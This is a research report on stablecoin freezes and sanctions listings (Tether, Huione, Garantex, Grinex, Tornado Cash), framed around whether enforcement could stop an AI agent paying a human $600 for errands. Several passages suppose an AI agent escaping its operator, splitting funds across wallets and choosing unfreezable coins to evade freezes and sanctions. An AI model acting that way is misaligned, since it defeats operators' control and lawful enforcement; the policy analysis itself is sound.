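The highest totals come from *Are crypto anti-money laundering policies effective?*, a 2025 working paper by Griffin, Mei and Wang, as cited in *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026). Griffin and his colleagues conclude that freezes and anti-money-laundering enforcement "have been costly to criminals", according to DL News' *Market structure bill risks creating an ‘illicit finance superhighway’ for DeFi*.

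Their USDC total is about ten times the other two. AMLBot and Wu's team selected addresses differently but got almost the same USDC figure, so the $1 billion is either wrong or includes something they left out. USDC also circulates on blockchains that neither covered, and an issuer may have released some of the money later. The USDT totals are easier to reconcile, since Wu's team excluded Tron, where AMLBot found more than half of the frozen USDT.

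AMLBot's figures give an average of about $453,000 per blocked USDT address and $293,000 per USDC address. A few very large wallets raise these averages, so they are a poor guide to the typical address. Wu and colleagues measured each balance just before the freeze. Of the 1,990 USDT addresses, 146 held nothing and another 250 held less than $1,000, together about a fifth. Of the 123 USDC addresses, 30 held less than $1,000, or about a quarter. The typical blocked address therefore held more than $1,000, but balances like the helper's are not rare on the lists.

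The researchers read the low balances as a sign that some owners had moved their money before the freeze. That is probably right for many owners, since every address in the sample had received the coin at some point. But a phisher who collects small sums might never hold much at once, and 431 of the USDT addresses showed the phishing pattern. Either way, an issuer that blocks an almost empty wallet was probably dealing with a larger case that included the wallet.

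Tether froze about $182 million in five Tron wallets on 11 January 2026, after a law enforcement request (The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses* (2026)). Each wallet held between about $12 million and $50 million, according to HODL FM's *Tether freezes 182M USDT Tron wallets* (2026). That sum would pay for about 303,000 errands at $600 each.

The connection with Venezuela is less certain than some accounts suggest. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) states as fact that the wallets were linked to PDVSA, the state oil company, and calls the freeze Tether's largest ever. The Blind Spot's *Tether faces its Euroclear moment* reports that analysts suspected a Venezuelan owner but that nobody had officially confirmed it. Tether mentioned only an ongoing investigation. In April 2026 Tether froze a larger sum, $344.2 million, which TRM Labs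 links to Iran's central bank.

### Whether a freeze would reach the $600

The contract sets no minimum balance, so the issuer can block a wallet holding $600 with the same instruction it would use for one holding $50 million. But somebody has to tell the issuer which address to block. The five wallets in January held enough money to attract investigators. Nobody has to report an errand payment between two unhosted wallets, and if both parties are satisfied, there is no victim to complain.

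An issuer could stop the $600 payment only if it already had a reason to distrust the payer's wallet. For example, the coins' rightful owner might have reported them stolen, or an earlier helper might have shown the police where their own payment came from. Without such a lead, the payment will go through before anyone looks at it.

The issuer could later freeze either wallet. Freezing the payer's wallet would block further payments from it but leave the $600 with the helper. Freezing the helper's wallet would keep the helper from spending the $600, even though the payer had already received the work.

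Freezes are more useful against a payer who keeps a lot of money in one place. An AI that wanted to hire 200 people at $600 each would need $120,000. If it kept the money in one wallet, a single helper's report could get everything left frozen. A payer who spread the money over many wallets would lose much less. *Enforcement Speeds In DeFi* (Charoenwong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models this as a contest in which new wallets cost nothing and enforcement capacity is limited. It concludes that enforcement would stay incomplete even if investigators acted instantly, because tracing money through a large network of transactions takes too much computation.

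Software might find suspicious wallets that nobody has reported. Juvinski and colleagues trained several models to recognise them from 68 features, such as whether a wallet had received money from a mixer or from an address already under suspicion. They tested the models on 3,287 Ethereum wallets, and one of the best models wrongly flagged only one of the 1,623 normal wallets.

However, slightly more than half the wallets in the test were suspicious, compared with fewer than 1% of the 55 million in the full dataset. At one error in 1,623, the model would flag about 34,000 innocent wallets in that dataset. Three other models flagged no innocent wallets, but the test is too small to show that their error rate is below one in a thousand. The researchers also applied strict criteria when they chose the normal wallets, so a random sample would probably be harder to classify. They present the models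 as a way for compliance staff to decide which cases to examine first, and don't claim that a flag proves a crime.

Payment for the errand would be harder to spot than the cases the detection models were trained on, which involved hacks, phishing, sanctions and earlier freezes. If an AI agent earned its coins honestly and sent $600 to a stranger, the transfer would look like a freelancer's fee. A wallet that paid the same amount to dozens of people might stand out, but so might a small company's payroll.

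A freeze doesn't identify the wallet's owner, but it can prompt the owner to come forward, because anyone who wants the money back has to explain themselves to the issuer or a court. The owner has a strong incentive to do so for $44 million and very little for $600. An AI with no legal identity couldn't bring a claim, so its operator would have to come forward or give up the money.

### Huione and the "unfreezable" dollar

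Huione Guarantee, a business of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group, was a marketplace spread over thousands of messaging channels. Merchants sold money-laundering services, stolen data and deepfake technology, and Huione guaranteed the transactions. Researchers tracked $11 billion, mostly in USDT, over three years that they believed was connected to scams, according to The Record's *Tether freezes $29 million of cryptocurrency connected to Cambodian marketplace*.

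On 13 July 2024 Tether blocked a Tron wallet holding 29.62 million USDT. The next day Bitrace, a blockchain analysis company, linked the wallet to Huione. The blocked sum was less than 0.3% of the $11 billion.

That September the group launched its own dollar token, USDH. Its issuer could not freeze it or restrict transfers, according to CryptoSlate's *Shadowy marketplace Huione launches USDH stablecoin to evade scrutiny*. Huione promoted USDH as a safer alternative but kept accepting USDT. In 2025 FinCEN named Huione a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed cutting it off from the US financial system. FinCEN estimated that the group had laundered at least $4 billion since 2021, including $37 million for North Korean hackers, according to DL News' *US cuts off Huione over $4bn crypto laundering*.

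USDH doesn't seem to have replaced USDT, even for Huione. Global Ledger's *Registered in Poland, Sanctioned by the U.S, Still Operational* found that the group's Tron wallets were still active between 1 May and 17 June 2025, and that some repeatedly sent 2 million USDT at a time to unhosted wallets. Nearly a year after the freeze, Huione was still using a coin that Tether could block. It is unclear what became of USDH after that.

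USDH may have had limited success partly because a dollar token is only useful to people who can exchange it for a dollar. USDT has buyers on exchanges and at cash desks all over the world, whereas USDH depended mainly on Huione and its customers. A helper in Lisbon offered 600 USDH would have trouble selling it and good reason to ask why the payer had chosen it. An AI payer trying to avoid freezes would find bitcoin much easier to spend than USDH, although bitcoin's price fluctuates.

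The Huione case is weak evidence that freezes drive criminals away from the large stablecoins, since Huione kept using them. It is stronger evidence that blocking one wallet doesn't close a business. Freezes can help close an organisation that keeps its working funds in a few places, as the Russian exchange Garantex did.

### The GENIUS Act

In July 2025 the United States passed its first comprehensive federal law on stablecoins, the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins (GENIUS) Act. Issuers must back their coins fully with safe, easily sold assets, publish regular reports on those assets and accept federal supervision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Stablecoin Oversight Poses Challenges as Digital Currency Grows*, the act also makes issuers subject to the Bank Secrecy Act.

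The act requires issuers to have the technical ability to freeze, burn or otherwise restrict tokens so that they can comply with law enforcement directives, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. An American company therefore could not lawfully issue a payment stablecoin designed like USDH.

The act takes effect by 18 January 2027, eighteen months after it became law. The rules that would specify the blocking duty were still proposals in early November 2026.

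The act requires issuers to be able to obey an order, but not to know who holds their coins. A US issuer would have to block the wallet used to pay for the errand if the police had its address and a lawful order, but the act would make no difference if they didn't have the address.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center also say that US law only partly covers services that let people swap or move coins without a company holding them, and sometimes leaves these services out entirely. Someone with a coin that its issuer can freeze could use such a service to exchange it for one that nobody can freeze.

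### Objections to freezes, and the issuers' replies

Critics worry first about mistaken freezes. AMLBot reports that Tether releases addresses when an investigation clears them. But according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a 2026 guide by the law firm EMM Legal, Tether has released only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blocked. The rate may be low because Tether makes few mistakes or because owners find it too hard to get them corrected. Tether blocked 4,858 addresses in a twelve-month period, according to the guide, so even a small error rate would affect a fair number of people.

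A single address can also hold many people's money. *CeFi vs. DeFi* describes how blocking a shared pool of coins would trap the shares of honest and dishonest users alike. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when World Liberty Financial, a company backed by Donald Trump, froze wallets holding its stablecoin, USD1, that belonged to the exchange HTX. HTX says the money was ordinary customers' deposits and wants the freeze reversed, as CryptoSlate's *Trump’s family crypto feud spills into customer accounts after wallet freeze* reports. HTX then dropped USD1 and began converting customers' balances into USDT. World Liberty has not explained what evidence it requires before it freezes a wallet. A helper who kept their $600 on such an exchange could lose access to it even if nobody had looked at the errand.

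To seize property, US police normally have to show a court its connection to a crime. An analysis on Mondaq describes voluntary freezes by stablecoin issuers as a departure from this, because police can simply ask the issuer to freeze the funds. In April 2025, Tether froze about $44.7 million at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas firm, sued for the release of the money or damages, arguing that the police and Tether had bypassed the formal procedure for international requests. AMLBot described the case as undecided.

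Circle has a better answer to this complaint than Tether. It ties freezes to formal legal grounds, promises to publish every blocked address and the amount in it, and will lift a block once the legal reason no longer applies. Tether's main answer is that its quick freezes and reissued tokens have returned millions of dollars to victims. Tether can also destroy tokens, which makes an error harder to undo, although Spark says Tether does this only when a court order authorises it.

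Theft victims complain instead that issuers act too late or not at all. Range reports that police generally don't ask Circle for temporary freezes, because a freeze does nothing for the victim if the coins can't be reissued. Circle says it should act when the law requires it, not on its own suspicion. This helps explain why AMLBot's counts show about 20 blocked USDT addresses for every blocked USDC address. (AMLBot gives the ratio as 30, which matches its dollar totals but not its address counts.) USDC is also used less for illicit purposes, according to an earlier AMLBot study.

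Tether has faced the same criticism despite freezing far more. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable* reports that tracing tools Tether uses had identified a wallet as Huione's while the wallet was moving vast sums of USDT. Tether said it could not comment on analytics firms' claims or ongoing investigations. A label in a tracing tool is weaker grounds for a freeze than a police request, and an issuer that relied on labels alone would make more mistakes. But as ICIJ points out, Tether's terms would have allowed it to act.

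The two complaints conflict, and the first is more likely to affect a helper. Suppose an AI paid for the errand with stolen USDC or USDT, and the police later asked the issuer to block every address the stolen coins had reached. The helper couldn't spend the $600 they had honestly earned, and a lawyer's letter would probably cost more than that.

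## Sanctions listings, from Tornado Cash to Garantex

A sanctions listing is broader than an issuer's freeze because it covers the named person's dealings in every currency. If the United States had listed the person behind the $600, it would have been illegal for any American business to handle the money or for an American helper to accept it.

### Who has to obey a listing

OFAC, the US sanctions office, keeps several lists, the most prominent being the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. That list held more than 9,000 names in 2021, according to OFAC's guidance for the crypto industry. A company that is not named still counts as listed if listed people own half or more of it, separately or together.

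The list binds all "US persons": citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone inside the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A US person who holds a listed person's property must "block" it. For cryptocurrency, this means denying everyone access to the coins and reporting them to OFAC within ten business days and again every year. The coins still belong to their owner, and the holder may release them only when OFAC authorises it or the sanctions end. An exchange may tell the customer that it has blocked the coins, according to OFAC's *Questions on Virtual Currency*, and the customer can apply for their release.

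Civil liability is generally strict, so a US person can owe a penalty without knowing, or having reason to know, that the other party was listed. A helper in Ohio who took $600 from a listed payer could be liable despite knowing only the payer's username. OFAC weighs the circumstances before acting and would be unlikely to pursue someone over a few days of errands.

Foreign companies also have legal reasons to comply. A company that causes a US person to break sanctions commits a violation itself, and OFAC can list anyone who gives a listed person financial or technological support. Commercial reasons are probably stronger. RUSI's *Enhancing the EU Response to Crypto-Enabled Sanctions Circumvention* points out that an exchange needs customers, access to ordinary money, trading partners, payment processors and a place in app stores. An issuer such as Tether also needs somewhere to keep the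 dollars and bonds that back its coin. A cash desk that deals only in banknotes with local customers has much less to lose by ignoring sanctions.

### Wallet addresses on the list

OFAC has published cryptocurrency addresses since 2018. Each address appears under a listed name as an identifying detail, like a passport number, with the currency's symbol in front of it. OFAC's search tool finds an address only if the user enters it exactly.

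OFAC warns that the published addresses are "not likely to be exhaustive". A business that discovers another wallet belonging to a listed person has to block it too. OFAC suggests using the published addresses to find others in the same wallet, according to Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021).

*Cryptocurrency Addresses on OFAC Sanctions List*, the law firm Venable's note on the first listings, predicted that sophisticated users would probably use each address only once. Comparing the $600 payment with the published addresses would catch a listed payer who reused one of them. Catching a payer who used a new address would take tracing software and an earlier transaction linking that address to the old ones.

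### Garantex keeps trading

Garantex was a Russian exchange that Western governments could easily identify, so its case shows what a listing can do against a known target. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market*, it opened in late 2019 with an Estonian registration but did most of its business in Moscow and St Petersburg. ICIJ's *E.U. sanctions Russian crypto exchange Garantex* (2025) describes how customers could bring roubles in cash to its offices and leave with cryptocurrency. A handler who needed to pay a recruit abroad could have used such a service.

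Garantex lost its Estonian licence in February 2022, and OFAC listed it on 5 April. The Treasury had linked more than $100 million of its transactions to criminals and darknet markets, including nearly $6 million from the ransomware gang Conti. OFAC formally listed it on the broader ground that it operated in Russia's financial sector.

Garantex kept operating for almost three years after it was listed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* alleges that it moved its working wallets to new addresses every day so that American exchanges could not recognise and block them. Large foreign exchanges may also have kept dealing with it. *UK sanctions crypto network as bank-equivalent over $90B flows*, from the crypto news site Blockport, cites an unnamed firm's estimate that the exchange HTX sent Garantex about $1.95 billion in 2022.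 The estimate covers the whole year, so some of the money may have moved before the listing.

The Justice Department counted at least $96 billion in Garantex transactions between April 2019 and March 2025, an average of about $1.35 billion a month. The total combines trade from before and after the sanctions listing, so it can't show whether the listing slowed Garantex down.

The exchange closed within days of facing other measures. The European Union listed it in late February 2025. On 5 March Tether blocked Garantex wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles, about $28 million, and Garantex suspended all services, including withdrawals, according to Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025). The next day the US Secret Service seized three of its web domains. German and Finnish police seized its servers. The Justice Department put the frozen money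 at over $26 million, which probably includes much of what Tether had blocked.

The frozen USDT was worth less than Garantex's average daily turnover, but the exchange stopped withdrawals before police seized its website. Although Garantex changed its addresses daily, investigators had evidently located enough of its USDT at one time to stop it from paying customers. The Justice Department thanked Tether and the analytics firm Elliptic for their help.

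The operation may also have identified some payers. US authorities had obtained earlier copies of Garantex's servers, including its customer and accounting databases, which the 2022 listing could not have given them. According to the indictment, Garantex once told Russian police that a co-founder's account was unverified, although it had his identity documents on file, so its records may be more complete than its reputation suggests. If a Russian officer bought a recruit's USDT there under his own name, investigators might now be able to find him.

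### Grinex and the rouble token

Garantex moved its customers and funds to a new exchange called Grinex, according to OFAC, as summarised by the law firm Willkie (2025). Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions* reports that the Treasury alleges Garantex's officers set up Grinex after the March raid. Customers who had lost access to their money could recover it in A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble.

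Old Vector, a company in Kyrgyzstan, issues the rouble token A7A5. The deposits behind it are reportedly at Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank. According to RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine*, users deposit roubles in Russia, receive A7A5, and swap it for USDT on a connected platform when they need to pay somebody abroad. Tether can't freeze the money while it is in A7A5. The risk of a freeze returns when users swap to USDT, which they do because few people outside Russia's circle of trading partners would want a rouble token.

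OFAC listed Garantex again on 14 August 2025, this time with Grinex. Britain listed Grinex, Old Vector and six others on 20 August, according to Mayer Brown's *Russia Ukraine Sanctions Update* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) and RUSI report widely differing estimates of the trade around these listings.

Grinex lasted eight more months. In April 2026 it announced that it was suspending operations after losing about $13 million in USDT to a cyberattack, which it blamed on Western intelligence agencies. Elliptic reported the announcement. In *Why Europe must disable Russia’s crypto ecosystem*, Bullough doubts the accusation and suspects activist hackers, perhaps working with Ukrainians, because Western governments tend to act through the courts and with Tether's cooperation. He adds that the closure noticeably reduced trade in A7A5.

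| Date | Event | Reported volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | US lists Garantex | Over $100 million linked to criminals by then | U.S. Department of the Treasury |
| March 2025 | Freeze and seizures | At least $96 billion processed since April 2019 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| July 2025 | Grinex not yet listed | $51.17 billion in A7A5 to date | Chainalysis, in The Hacker News |
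| August 2025 | US and UK list Grinex | $9.3 billion in four months | UK government, in The Hacker News |
| Not stated | After A7A5's launch | About $93.3 billion in A7A5 in under a year | RUSI |
| April 2026 | Grinex suspends operations | About $13 million reported stolen | Bullough |

The British figure is much lower than Chainalysis's, probably because it covers less of the token's trade. Finance Magnates refers to about $9 billion in A7A5 moving on a single exchange. If the other two A7A5 figures measure the same thing, about $42 billion was traded after July 2025, so the August listings can't have stopped trade in the token.

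RUSI puts A7A5's transfers at nearly $8 billion a month, almost six times Garantex's average. But a count of token transfers includes the same token each time it moves, and a group can pass tokens among its own wallets. RUSI judges that Grinex worked on a smaller scale than Garantex, mostly for Russian users and services close to them, so a helper hired abroad, in Lisbon for example, could do little with a Grinex account.

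Both exchanges kept trading after governments listed them and stopped when they lost dollar stablecoins. The listings still created burdens, including the work of changing wallets every day and, later, building a new exchange and token. RUSI concludes that sanctions weakened the network but did not eliminate it.

### Britain lists HTX

A British sanctions package in May 2026 listed 14 more companies and four people, including the A7 payments network around the rouble token, a Kyrgyz bank and three Georgian companies. The UK government's *UK cracks down on backdoor Russian sanctions evasion with tough new measures* (2026) reports that A7 claimed to have moved more than $90 billion in 2025. The Moscow Times' *Britain Imposes New Sanctions on Russian Crypto Infrastructure* (2026) presents this as Britain's own assessment, but the figure came from A7, which has reasons to exaggerate.

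The best-known name was Huobi Global S.A., which Tabahriti, reporting for Reuters, describes as one of the world's largest exchanges, founded in China in 2013 and now called HTX. The UK government's *List of Russia sanctions designations, 26 May 2026* (2026) lists it among those that made funds, goods or technology available to Russia's financial sector. The press release also mentions a "major global cryptocurrency exchange", probably HTX, that Britain suspects of channelling over $1.5 billion back to the Kremlin.

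HTX replied that Huobi Global S.A. is a separate legal entity and that the listing does not affect its exchange or its users' money, according to Blockport. An exchange can consist of several companies in several countries, so listing companies by name leaves room for this kind of argument. TRM Labs' *UK Designates Huobi, Exmo, Bitpapa, and 11 Other Entities* advises compliance teams to watch for money flowing to successor businesses as well as to the listed ones.

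RUSI found signs that the listing had a quick effect. Other large exchanges reacted, some customers tried to withdraw or reroute their money, and payment companies reassessed their dealings with HTX. The evidence comes from a meeting with policymakers and crypto experts in early June, a week or two after the listing, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. RUSI expects new channels to appear.

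Listing an exchange can stop payments from people no government has named. If the payer kept the $600 at HTX and sent it to a helper's account at a British exchange, the British exchange would have good reason to block the deposit once its software traced the coins to HTX. It wouldn't need to know anything about the payer, and it would have the same reason to block deposits from HTX's honest customers.

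The European Union has begun to use wider measures. Its April 2026 package banned transactions with Russian crypto platforms, and by the summer the European Commission was considering a ban on crypto services from entire third countries linked to sanctions evasion. RUSI argues for focusing on the places where people exchange Russian tokens for USDT or ordinary money.

### Tornado Cash, a program on a sanctions list

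Tornado Cash is a mixer made up of smart contracts, whereas Garantex had owners, offices and customer records. People deposit coins in the mixer and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 and again that November. The reason was money laundering, including of more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

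Six Tornado Cash users sued with funding from Coinbase, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided their case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, on 26 November 2024. The argument centered on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. OFAC therefore had to show that Tornado Cash's contracts were property.

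The Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts were not property. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that nobody, including the developers, could alter, delete, restrict or control these contracts after their release. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, which also carries out sales by itself, but the appeals judges replied that a vending machine has an owner and the contracts did not. Levin, McDonald and colleagues also summarise the holding as applying to immutable contracts in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*.

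The Treasury did not appeal, but the sanctions stayed in force until it lifted them on 21 March 2025, as it told the trial court in U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025). Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision* quotes the Treasury's reason for lifting them, which was the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions on activity in new technological and legal settings.

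The Treasury read the ruling narrowly. It argued, according to the industry advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, that the judges had not settled whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, or whether the contracts that someone could still change were property. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns developers that adding a way to upgrade a contract may bring it back under OFAC's authority.

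### If the payer is software with no owner

Most AI agents, unlike the Tornado Cash code at issue in *Van Loon*, have an operator who can change them or switch them off. If the US government identified the operator, it could add them to its sanctions list, and US businesses would have to block the operator's coins, including those in the agent's wallet. *Van Loon* would be little help to the operator, because the ruling was about code that nobody controls, and USDC is much easier to classify as property than a program is.

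An agent that had escaped its operator would be a harder case. It could still fall outside the exact terms of *Van Loon*, because the company whose computers it ran on could delete it. But OFAC would also have to show that a foreign person or entity had an interest in the coins, and it is unclear who that would be if the agent earned them and nobody else could spend them. The Treasury could argue that the agent is an entity, which would again raise the question it said the judges had left undecided about Tornado Cash.

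No court seems likely to settle this soon. *Van Loon* binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and courts elsewhere could disagree. Congress could also extend the statute to software. Either change would make it easier to list an ownerless agent but would not make the agent comply. While Tornado Cash was on the list, no one could switch off its contracts, and the sanctions affected only the people and companies that might have used them.

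### What a listing would do to the $600

If the payer is on a sanctions list and uses a known address, a licensed exchange should block the helper's deposit. The helper would already have done the errands and would have to apply to OFAC to use the money. The listing stops the payment in this case, but the government must have identified the payer beforehand.

A known broker is a more practical target for sanctions. Listing the broker who probably paid the three saboteurs described by RUSI would give exchanges a reason to block later payments from the broker's wallet, whoever ordered them. The broker could open new wallets, as Garantex did, but would lose any customers who needed to cash out through a regulated exchange.

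A sanctions listing does not stop a payer whom nobody has identified. Governments mostly investigate people for terrorism, drug trafficking, weapons programmes and similar threats, rather than for paying strangers to collect parcels.

OFAC does not mention AI agents in its questions and answers on virtual currency, but it makes clear that sanctions duties are the same in cryptocurrency as in ordinary money, and that they apply to technology companies and individual users. The natural reading is that an American who owns an agent answers for its payments. Because liability is strict, the owner could be penalised if the agent hired a listed person, even if the owner did not know it had hired anyone. Owners therefore have a reason to choose a wallet that screens recipients, as Coinbase's and Circle's do.

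If OFAC managed to list an AI agent that had no owner, it could penalise only those who dealt with it. A helper who had shown a passport to sell the $600 in cryptocurrency would be the easiest of them to find.
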